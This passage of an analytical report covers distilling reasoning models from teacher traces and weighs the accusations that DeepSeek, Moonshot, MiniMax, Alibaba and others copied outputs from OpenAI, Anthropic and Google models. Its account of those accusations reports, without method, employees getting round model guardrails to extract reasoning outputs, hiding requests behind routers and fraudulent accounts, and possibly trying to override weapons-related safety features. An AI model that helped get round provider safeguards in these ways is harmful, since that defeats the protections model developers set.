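| RL only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed the best closed models in mathematics. The same model scored far below GPT-4o and Claude on the science and programming tests. AIME problems require few facts and a lot of careful work, so a small model that has learned to work carefully can do well on them. Science questions require more knowledge than the 1.5-billion-parameter model has.

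A comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models shows how much learning from a teacher helped. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained on the 800,000 examples, while the other went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science problems, with 512 attempts per step. The distilled model scored 25.6 points higher on the AIME and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

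Smaller models had even more trouble with RL. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming meaningfully more accurate. Another 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the AIME after RL, while the distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%.

Someone still has to train the teacher, so the comparison doesn't make distillation a cheaper way to discover good reasoning. DeepSeek trained its teacher from a 671-billion-parameter base model. The RL-only model also started with no example traces, which is a harder start than most developers would choose. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more RL. For a company that can read a rival's traces and only wants to catch up, the first point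 matters more.

### Choosing questions and teachers

In *OpenThoughts*, the largest public study of how to build such a dataset, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the process at a time. For each one, they made 31,600 examples, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on them, and tested it on mathematics, programming and science.

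The source of the questions had one of the largest effects. Models trained on the best and worst datasets of programming questions had average scores 17 points apart. Mixing sources for variety lowered the average, from 41.3% with the best two sources of programming questions to 36.4% with the best sixteen. It also helped to pick questions that another model rated as difficult or answered at length, much as Muennighoff and colleagues had done by other means. Having the teacher answer one question sixteen times worked about as well as having it answer sixteen different questions, so a copier can build a large dataset from fairly few questions.

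Checking the teacher's answers brought no significant gain. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing bad ones, and none clearly beat keeping everything.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though R1 outscored it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of university entrance problems from India. With mathematics questions, students averaged 44.2% after training on QwQ's traces and 41.6% after training on R1's. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 30.6%. The experiments don't establish why, but they show that the most capable model isn't necessarily the best one to copy.

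The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, all with traces from QwQ-32B. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.0% before training. On the 2025 exam, which Guha and colleagues had set aside until their experiments were finished, it scored 53.3%. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 38.0% on that exam, although its teacher, R1, is larger than QwQ-32B.

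### What a student needs from a trace

If wrong answers do so little harm, the student must be learning something other than the answers. To find out what, Li and colleagues damaged traces in different ways before training on them. They began with 4,618 traces that ended in correct answers, generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ. In some versions they changed the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits at random or deleting sentences with words like "wait". In others they used a language model to divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or swapped them for steps from other problems.

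The table gives the student's average score on the four sets of mathematics problems. (The untrained student's average is 54.2%, calculated from its four scores; the paper's table prints 56.7%.)

| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| No sentences with "wait" and similar words | 63.0 |
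| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Student models could learn almost as well from traces with wrong answers and nonsensical sums as from correct ones, provided that the steps followed in a sensible order. Shuffling all the steps removed most of the benefit. Models trained on the shuffled traces still wrote long traces full of second thoughts, but more than 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. They had learned the vocabulary of reasoning without learning how to use it, much as the ChatGPT copies had picked up ChatGPT's style.

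The results suggest that errors inside steps do a student model little harm, while breaks in the connection between steps do a lot. Li and colleagues say that structure matters and content does not, which is a little too strong. Content matters once enough of it is gone, since the student could hardly solve anything when every digit was random. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as using traces with wrong answers, but those traces may contain many correct steps because a capable model wrote them.

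Other experiments also suggest that wrong answers in the traces do little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 Gemini traces, and it improved by 23 points on the AIME even though Claude graded only 53.6% of the traces as correct. Guha and colleagues gained nothing from removing wrong answers. Someone who can read a model's traces can therefore copy it without an answer checker.

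### How much the student already knew

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples nearly doubled a student model's score on a hard exam. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated an ability it had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says more firmly that the result reveals a capability latent in the pretrained weights.

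Li and colleagues have more direct evidence. Before training student models on traces, they let them make many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After training on 17,000 R1 traces, a student solved about as many problems in one attempt as it had in 2 to 16 attempts before. Students that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from traces. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts at each, and training on traces barely helped it. The researchers also got most of the improvement by adjusting fewer than 5% of a model's parameters, which is more like learning a new way of working than learning a body of knowledge.

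However, the latent-ability explanation fits small datasets better than large ones. On the 2024 AIME, training on the 17,000 R1 traces raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 16.7% to 56.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same traces scored 14.3%, according to Guha and colleagues, which is about what Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scores without any traces. But their later models of that size scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million, and 69.0% with 1.2 million better-chosen ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 50.4% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. A weaker student can learn much of the same behaviour, but it needs far more text than a strong one, which may need only a few demonstrations. Collecting that much text from a commercial API is harder to hide.

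### Limits of the evidence

The scores come from different test set-ups, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little. Before training on traces, the same 32-billion-parameter student scored 26.7% in one study and 16.7% in another. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 49.1% on GPQA Diamond when DeepSeek tested it and 33.2% when Guha and colleagues did. They report that OpenThinker3-7B beats it by 20.5 points on that test, but the lead would be under 5 points by DeepSeek's figure. Most gains from training on traces are too large for differences in set-up to explain, but the rankings of the finished models are much less certain.

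Some student models may also have seen the test problems. The 2024 AIME took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and its problems and solutions were on the web. All three groups removed near-copies of test questions from their own training examples, but this doesn't change what the models saw in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that its filter, which matches ten-word strings, can't detect paraphrases.

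The 2025 exam offers a partial check on whether the student had memorised the 2024 problems. Without budget forcing, s1 scored 50.0% on the 2024 exam and 26.7% on the 2025 one. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained s1.1 from the same student, using R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions, and it scored 56.7% and 50.0%. If the student had memorised the 2024 problems, both versions should have dropped sharply, so chance and the weaker traces from Gemini are more likely explanations for s1's drop. Both s1.1 and OpenThinker3-7B also did well on an exam that took place after Alibaba had released their base models.

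Most of the tests cover mathematics, programming and science problems with short, checkable answers, and the gains don't always extend beyond them. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, slightly below the 12.7% the model scored before it was trained on reasoning traces. Li and colleagues found that their student models kept most of their ability to follow instructions but got worse at school mathematics in other languages, where their teacher, QwQ, was even weaker than the students.

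Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are harder still to teach from reasoning traces, because the developer also needs records of what happened when the model acted. Nearly all of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are single exchanges, and the company warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that LG's EXAONE 4.0 was trained partly on long tool-use examples that included feedback from running the code or tools. A copier could collect such records by running the teacher on real tasks, but that takes more work than asking it exam questions.

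The students also scored below their teachers in most comparisons. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, about a twentieth the size of R1, trailed it by only about 7 points on the AIME and 9 on each of the other two tests.

### What the builders learned about their teachers

None of these groups needed to know how its teacher had learned to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini with R1 within a week of releasing s1, keeping the same questions and training procedure. They also tried Claude 3.7, whose traces worked less well than R1's. Li and colleagues took most of the traces for their damage experiments from a model whose developers had not disclosed their methods.

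This work produced detailed findings about how to train students, but they are a poor guide to how the teachers were trained. Rewarding correct answers was central to R1's training, yet students learned well even from R1 traces with wrong answers. Anyone who inferred R1's training from what worked for its students would wrongly conclude that correctness hardly mattered.

The style of the traces carried somewhat more information. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this was a product decision. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational voice, used a language model to rewrite more the same way, and had people check the results. The company says R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects this engineering. An attentive reader of the traces might have guessed that DeepSeek chose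 the voice on purpose, but could not have worked out the procedure.

Distillation makes such clues less reliable, because a student trained on R1's traces will tend to write in R1's voice even though nobody rewrote any examples for the student.

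## Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI says DeepSeek distilled its models, which OpenAI does not allow competitors to do. US officials have made the same accusation since January 2025. DeepSeek, whose licence for R1 lets anyone distil it, denies the central part of the accusation. Neither company has published the records that would show who is right.

The accusation could mean several things. DeepSeek might have trained R1 to imitate reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote, or used those models to grade, filter or rewrite text from its own models. Text from OpenAI's models might also have reached R1 by accident, because DeepSeek trained the base model on web pages that contained it. Of these, DeepSeek acknowledges only the accidental exposure.

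### Microsoft, OpenAI and Congress

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. This was before R1's release, so the timing fits the accusation. But Microsoft has not published how many requests were made, which models were involved or why it linked these people to DeepSeek.

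Heavy use of an API doesn't prove distillation, because DeepSeek had other reasons to use OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini, and DeepSeek used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers on two tests of open-ended tasks. For a later safety test, it had GPT-4o judge four models' answers to 9,330 questions, more than 37,000 answers in all. An investigator would have to read the requests to tell whether DeepSeek was testing models or collecting training data.

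When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not release it.

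The House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to imitate US models, and leading US companies told the committee that they had "high confidence" of this. On its web page for the report, the committee wrote that R1 "appears to have been built using stolen U.S. technology", but in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material.

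The most specific claims came from OpenAI. In a letter to the committee, which CyberScoop attributes to an unnamed executive, the company said an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting round its models' guardrails "to extract reasoning outputs". OpenAI added that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, which is weaker than saying that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. It was more direct about other uses, saying that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models "to grade model responses and filter and transform training data", according to Claims Journal (2025). OpenAI also believed that DeepSeek had probably used open-source models to create synthetic data (training text written by a model).

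Industry leaders also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for US models. Aliases suggest that the buyers expected the companies to object, but don't show what the buyers did with the accounts. OpenAI released no logs with its letter.

The letter also included observations of R1 itself, as an excerpt in CTech shows. Outsiders can test such claims because R1's weights are public. But similarities in style would be weak evidence, since R1's base model was trained on web data that included many answers from OpenAI's models.

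Tech Policy Press, covering the committee's report, noted that experts disagreed about R1's training. A year later, some people in Washington treated the question as settled. Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher, wrote in April 2026 testimony to the same committee that DeepSeek "carried out the first highly publicized distillation attack" to create R1. He cited DeepSeek's own description of using external data to improve the model, but that data need not have come from OpenAI.

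### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a new memo. The company said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", services that forward requests and hide where they come from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from US models "for distillation in programmatic ways". The News quotes both claims in a report from Reuters. According to FDD, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek relied on unauthorised resellers and may have tried to override safety features that cover chemical and biological weapons.

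The memo is mostly about later models. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) said the copying was meant to train "the next generation" of R1, and quoted OpenAI on "ongoing efforts to free-ride". If DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models in 2025, it is more plausible that the company had also done so in 2024, but that wouldn't show what R1, released in January 2025, was trained on.

The quoted passages don't include requests, outputs or counts. Writing code to access the models proves little, because APIs are meant to be used by programs. The routers are stronger evidence of concealment. But DeepSeek wrote in its R1 paper that access to o1's API was "challenging in mainland China", so it took o1's test scores from official reports. Anyone in China who wanted to use OpenAI's models, even just to test them, might have gone through a middleman. OpenAI says it knows these outputs were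 for distillation, but it hasn't explained how.

Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, responded that the conduct was "part of the CCP's playbook", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In April, he and the chair of another House committee opened an investigation into Chinese models. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and mentions concern about unauthorised distillation.

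### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The three agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, and that it had distilled twelve named US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

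DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. For each of the twelve models, the table gives the release date and the next model DeepSeek released in its V3 and R1 series.

| Model named in the advisory | Release | Next DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025 | V3 or R1-0528 |
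| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
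| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

(OpenAI has never released a "GPT-4 Mini" or a "GPT-4 Nano". The first could be GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and the second is almost certainly GPT-4.1 nano.)

Nine of the twelve models came out after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original version. Three of those nine, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also came out after the period that the agencies give. The most natural explanation is that "R1 and V3" refers to two series of models and the dates are approximate. In that case, most of the twelve would have been used to train later versions. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews could have contributed to R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. FDD also mentions developers who claimed that this update had drawn on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, so its outputs are more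 likely to have been used for V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could only have contributed to V3.2 or a later model.

That leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a mini model as sources for the original R1. None of these is a reasoning model, and the list of models doesn't include o1. The agencies' list of what DeepSeek extracted includes legal tasks, creative writing, question answering, agent functions and "writing using CoT drafts", but not mathematics or competitive programming, the subjects in which R1 stood out. The agencies say elsewhere in the advisory that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, and their list may be incomplete. But as published, it gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek built R1 on o1's reasoning.

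The agencies give no request logs, account records or examples of copied text for DeepSeek, though they may have intelligence that they can't publish. Their only figures for volume, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", cover six companies together.

They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the V3 technical report. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 10 billion tokens from US models would have been less than 0.1% of that, so distilled text can't explain much of the low cost of pretraining. It could have made a large difference later, though, because DeepSeek's whole fine-tuning dataset for R1 contained only about 4.3 billion tokens.

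The advisory names five other companies. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. They say Alibaba improved its Qwen models with outputs from Claude and GPT-5, MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding and agent functions. They accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Moonshot's listed sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly, so a model's presence on these lists doesn't by itself show that a company bypassed any restriction.

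Some of the skills listed in the advisory are hard to interpret. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled "supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimization" and that Moonshot distilled reinforcement learning. They might mean that the companies used US models to write fine-tuning examples or score their own models' attempts, or that engineers asked the US models for advice on training. Neither would show the companies how OpenAI or Anthropic trained its own models.

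The agencies recommend that US companies look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use as much as they can, and share what they find with cloud providers and one another. They also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the text less useful for training. An outside researcher who sends a model thousands of test questions might look much like a distiller and wouldn't know that the answers had been altered.

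### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 does not use OpenAI's models. R1's training started from examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, generated these examples, and V3 cleaned them up and translated them.

According to the paper, DeepSeek also used its own models for the jobs that OpenAI says OpenAI's models did. V3 judged some answers against a reference answer. It also compared pairs of answers, four times per pair, to produce 66,000 examples for a reward model. An older model, V2.5, wrote programs that generated tests for coding problems. DeepSeek used simple rules to remove traces that were repetitive or mixed languages.

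The R1 paper doesn't fully explain where the training data came from. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on model-written responses to 106,000 prompts, but doesn't name the model that wrote them. The paper also doesn't give the source of the examples that DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data. If OpenAI's outputs entered R1's training directly, they are more likely to be in these two datasets than in the reasoning examples.

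The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. In its supplement, DeepSeek responds to the accusation by saying that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it did not "intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

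This statement covers only pretraining. DeepSeek made a broader denial to the paper's referees, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted in Scientific American. If true, this rules out the most serious charge, but DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's models for grading or editing, or as a source of examples that don't involve reasoning.

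Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper. Tunstall couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but thought DeepSeek's training method probably worked well enough without them.

Peer review could not have settled the question. DeepSeek says it gave the referees its fine-tuning and RL data, but they would have had no way to confirm that this was all the data it had used. The public can't see the data, and the January 2026 version of the paper still gives its web address as "xxx". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher's essay responding to the *Nature* paper, calls for structured documentation of training data and independent audits.

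Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a company disclosure that DeepSeek obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. If DeepSeek used such data after pretraining, OpenAI's outputs could also have reached R1 through a supplier that used OpenAI's models to write examples without DeepSeek's knowledge.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. The January 2026 version of the paper repeats the company's statement about web pages, but that version came out before the memo and the advisory.

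### What DeepSeek could have copied from o1

OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning traces since releasing the model, four months before DeepSeek released R1. The simplest version of the accusation, that DeepSeek sent o1 hundreds of thousands of questions and saved its reasoning, is therefore unlikely. Others later did this with R1.

But a company doesn't need hundreds of thousands of traces to get a strong base model started. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME at the start of RL. After fine-tuning on the thousands of examples that DeepSeek says came from R1-Zero, it scored 59.0%. If DeepSeek employees had extracted a few thousand of o1's traces, as OpenAI's phrase "reasoning outputs" might imply, those traces could have had the same effect.

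By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero was a better source of reasoning traces than o1 would have been. It slightly outscored o1 on the same exam and could generate as many traces as DeepSeek wanted, without the risk of losing an OpenAI account. DeepSeek would have had more reason to extract o1's traces before R1-Zero worked. It hasn't published the dates of its training runs, so outsiders can't tell how long that period lasted.

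"Reasoning outputs" could also mean less sensitive text, such as the summaries of o1's reasoning shown to ChatGPT users or the worked solutions GPT-4o wrote on request. But training on short worked solutions made Li and colleagues' model worse at competition mathematics.

Final answers from o1 would have been useful for RL problems that had no answers. DeepSeek says it took its math problems from competitions held before 2023. Such problems normally come with answers, so DeepSeek had little need for o1's.

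OpenAI's claim about grading and filtering doesn't depend on hidden traces, because GPT-4o could have done both jobs through the ordinary API. DeepSeek's own V3 could also have done them, since it was about as good as GPT-4o on many tests and much better at mathematics. Using OpenAI's models for these jobs might have broken the company's terms and saved DeepSeek some work. But it would not explain how R1 learned to reason, because the reward for reasoning problems came mainly from rules that checked the final answer.

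### What R1-Zero rules out

R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best evidence that it did not train R1 on OpenAI's outputs. If the company trained R1-Zero without any example traces, as it says, the model could not have learned by imitating OpenAI's reasoning text after pretraining.

R1 went through more training stages than R1-Zero, so a defence of R1-Zero doesn't fully cover R1. The effect of those extra stages shows in the scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of another model.

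| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

In mathematics and science, R1-Zero was already about as good as R1. The later training stages mostly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers that people like, with a smaller gain in programming. OpenAI's outputs would have been useful for exactly these improvements, and the skills listed in the 2026 advisory are similar. DeepSeek could therefore have used OpenAI's models while making R1 without R1's mathematical reasoning coming directly from them.

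The remaining question is how much R1-Zero owed to its base model, whose training data included worked reasoning and some of OpenAI's answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that V3's base model would sometimes stop and reconsider its work before any RL, so RL strengthened a behavior that was already there.

If DeepSeek's dates are right, that habit can't have come from o1, because the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. The OpenAI text in the web pages it was trained on would have come from earlier models such as GPT-4, which did not write long traces full of second thoughts. People do write that way, for example on forums where they work through problems together.

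As a control, DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so the starting model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This supports the claim that RL can improve reasoning without any examples from o1. It doesn't show that a model can reach R1's level that way, and Alibaba's model may have been trained on text from other AI systems.

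Other groups got similar results with larger models. The DAPO project at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B and reached 50% on the 2024 AIME in about half as many steps as DeepSeek's own run on the same base model, which reached 47%. Tunstall cited replications when judging DeepSeek's denial and said that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". These experiments show that the RL stage works as DeepSeek describes, but they can't show which data DeepSeek used. Most of them began with base models from 2024 or later, whose training text probably also included some ChatGPT output.

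If OpenAI's text reached R1 only through the open web, DeepSeek did what almost every developer has done since 2023. OpenAI could still object that its models' answers improved a rival's base model, but that would be a much weaker complaint than the one it made to Congress, which alleged that DeepSeek employees deliberately got around its restrictions.

### When a model calls itself ChatGPT

Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as proof of distillation. A model has no independent knowledge of who made it. When someone asks its name, it produces a likely continuation, and the web contains many conversations where the answer is "ChatGPT". A base model trained on those conversations may give the same answer unless later training teaches it another name. V3's fine-tuning data did include examples about its identity, but such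 training doesn't work every time.

The evidence still counts for something, because a model trained directly on ChatGPT's answers would probably make this mistake more often. Let $D$ mean that DeepSeek trained on outputs it had collected from OpenAI, and $C$ that the model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(\text{not } D \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(C \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

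To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that 60% of models trained on such outputs would do this, compared with 40% of models trained only on web text. Someone who thought it 50% likely that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs would then raise that estimate to 60%.

Developers who copy another model's outputs can also easily remove this evidence by deleting any collected text that contains the word "ChatGPT". A model may therefore have learned from another company's outputs even if it always gives the right name, and a wrong name may come from badly filtered web pages instead.

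### Evidence that would settle the matter

OpenAI could run a stronger test without DeepSeek's cooperation. It says that it has identified accounts belonging to DeepSeek employees. If it kept the answers it sent them, it has text that R1 may have trained on, and R1's weights are public. For each question $x_i$ from those accounts, OpenAI could take the answer $a_i$ that it sent at the time and have the same version of the same model write a fresh answer $b_i$ with the same settings. It could then calculate

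$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log p_{\text{R1}}(a_i \mid x_i) - \log p_{\text{R1}}(b_i \mid x_i) \right]$$

Both answers come from the same model, so if R1 never saw the originals, $\Delta$ should be close to zero. If DeepSeek trained on the originals, R1 should assign them higher probability on average. DeepSeek went through its fine-tuning data two or three times, which might raise the probability of any one answer only slightly, but OpenAI could average over thousands of answers. A clearly positive result would be much better evidence than the existence of the accounts. A result near zero would be less conclusive, because DeepSeek might have rewritten the text before using it.

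DeepSeek could help by publishing the fine-tuning data for R1 and V3, with the source of each example. Since neither company is likely to show its files to the other, an independent auditor could search DeepSeek's data for passages from OpenAI's logs. Long exact matches would be hard to explain as coincidence. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of one half, its chance of writing the whole passage is about one in $10^{15}$. The auditor would have to exclude standard phrases, program code and anything also on the web. DeepSeek would also have to prove that its files were complete, perhaps with dated records from the training runs.

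Researchers could test whether OpenAI's text was necessary by training a large base model only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then applying DeepSeek's RL recipe. If that model learned to reason about as well as R1-Zero, R1's success would no longer suggest copying. The experiment would be expensive, and it wouldn't show what DeepSeek did in 2024.

None of these tests would reliably detect whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as graders or filters, because a grader's output determines which examples stay in the dataset but need not appear in it. To prove that DeepSeek used them this way, OpenAI would have to show requests sent from DeepSeek's accounts before January 2025 that contained R1's draft answers and instructions to score them or clean them up. If OpenAI has those requests, it could show them to an auditor without revealing anything about how it trains its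 own models.

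## Bulk collection of outputs from Claude and Gemini

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's public statements about DeepSeek mostly lacked such figures. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, but it is presumably one request and Claude's response. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its ban on this kind of copying.

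| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading against rubrics, and politically safe answers to questions that China censors |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of many tools together |

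DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the total. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it has high confidence in each attribution. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people on their services. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of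 the model's release.

If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is a good indication of who was behind the accounts. Outsiders can't check the description, because Anthropic hasn't released the metadata. The request totals are less certain than who was behind the accounts, because many of the requests came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic had to separate the two, and any mistakes would change the totals.

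Anthropic infers the purpose of the requests from their pattern. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Someone running a large benchmark also sends many similar requests, but a company that only wanted to test Claude would have little reason to send 13 million.

### Larger numbers by September

According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Anthropic gave much larger figures on 10 September in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period given.

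| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime but gave no totals for them. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have sent its February total in a little over four hours. The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so either the campaign grew sharply after the June letter or Anthropic later traced more traffic to it. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the traffic is hard to divide between companies.

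### Google's case

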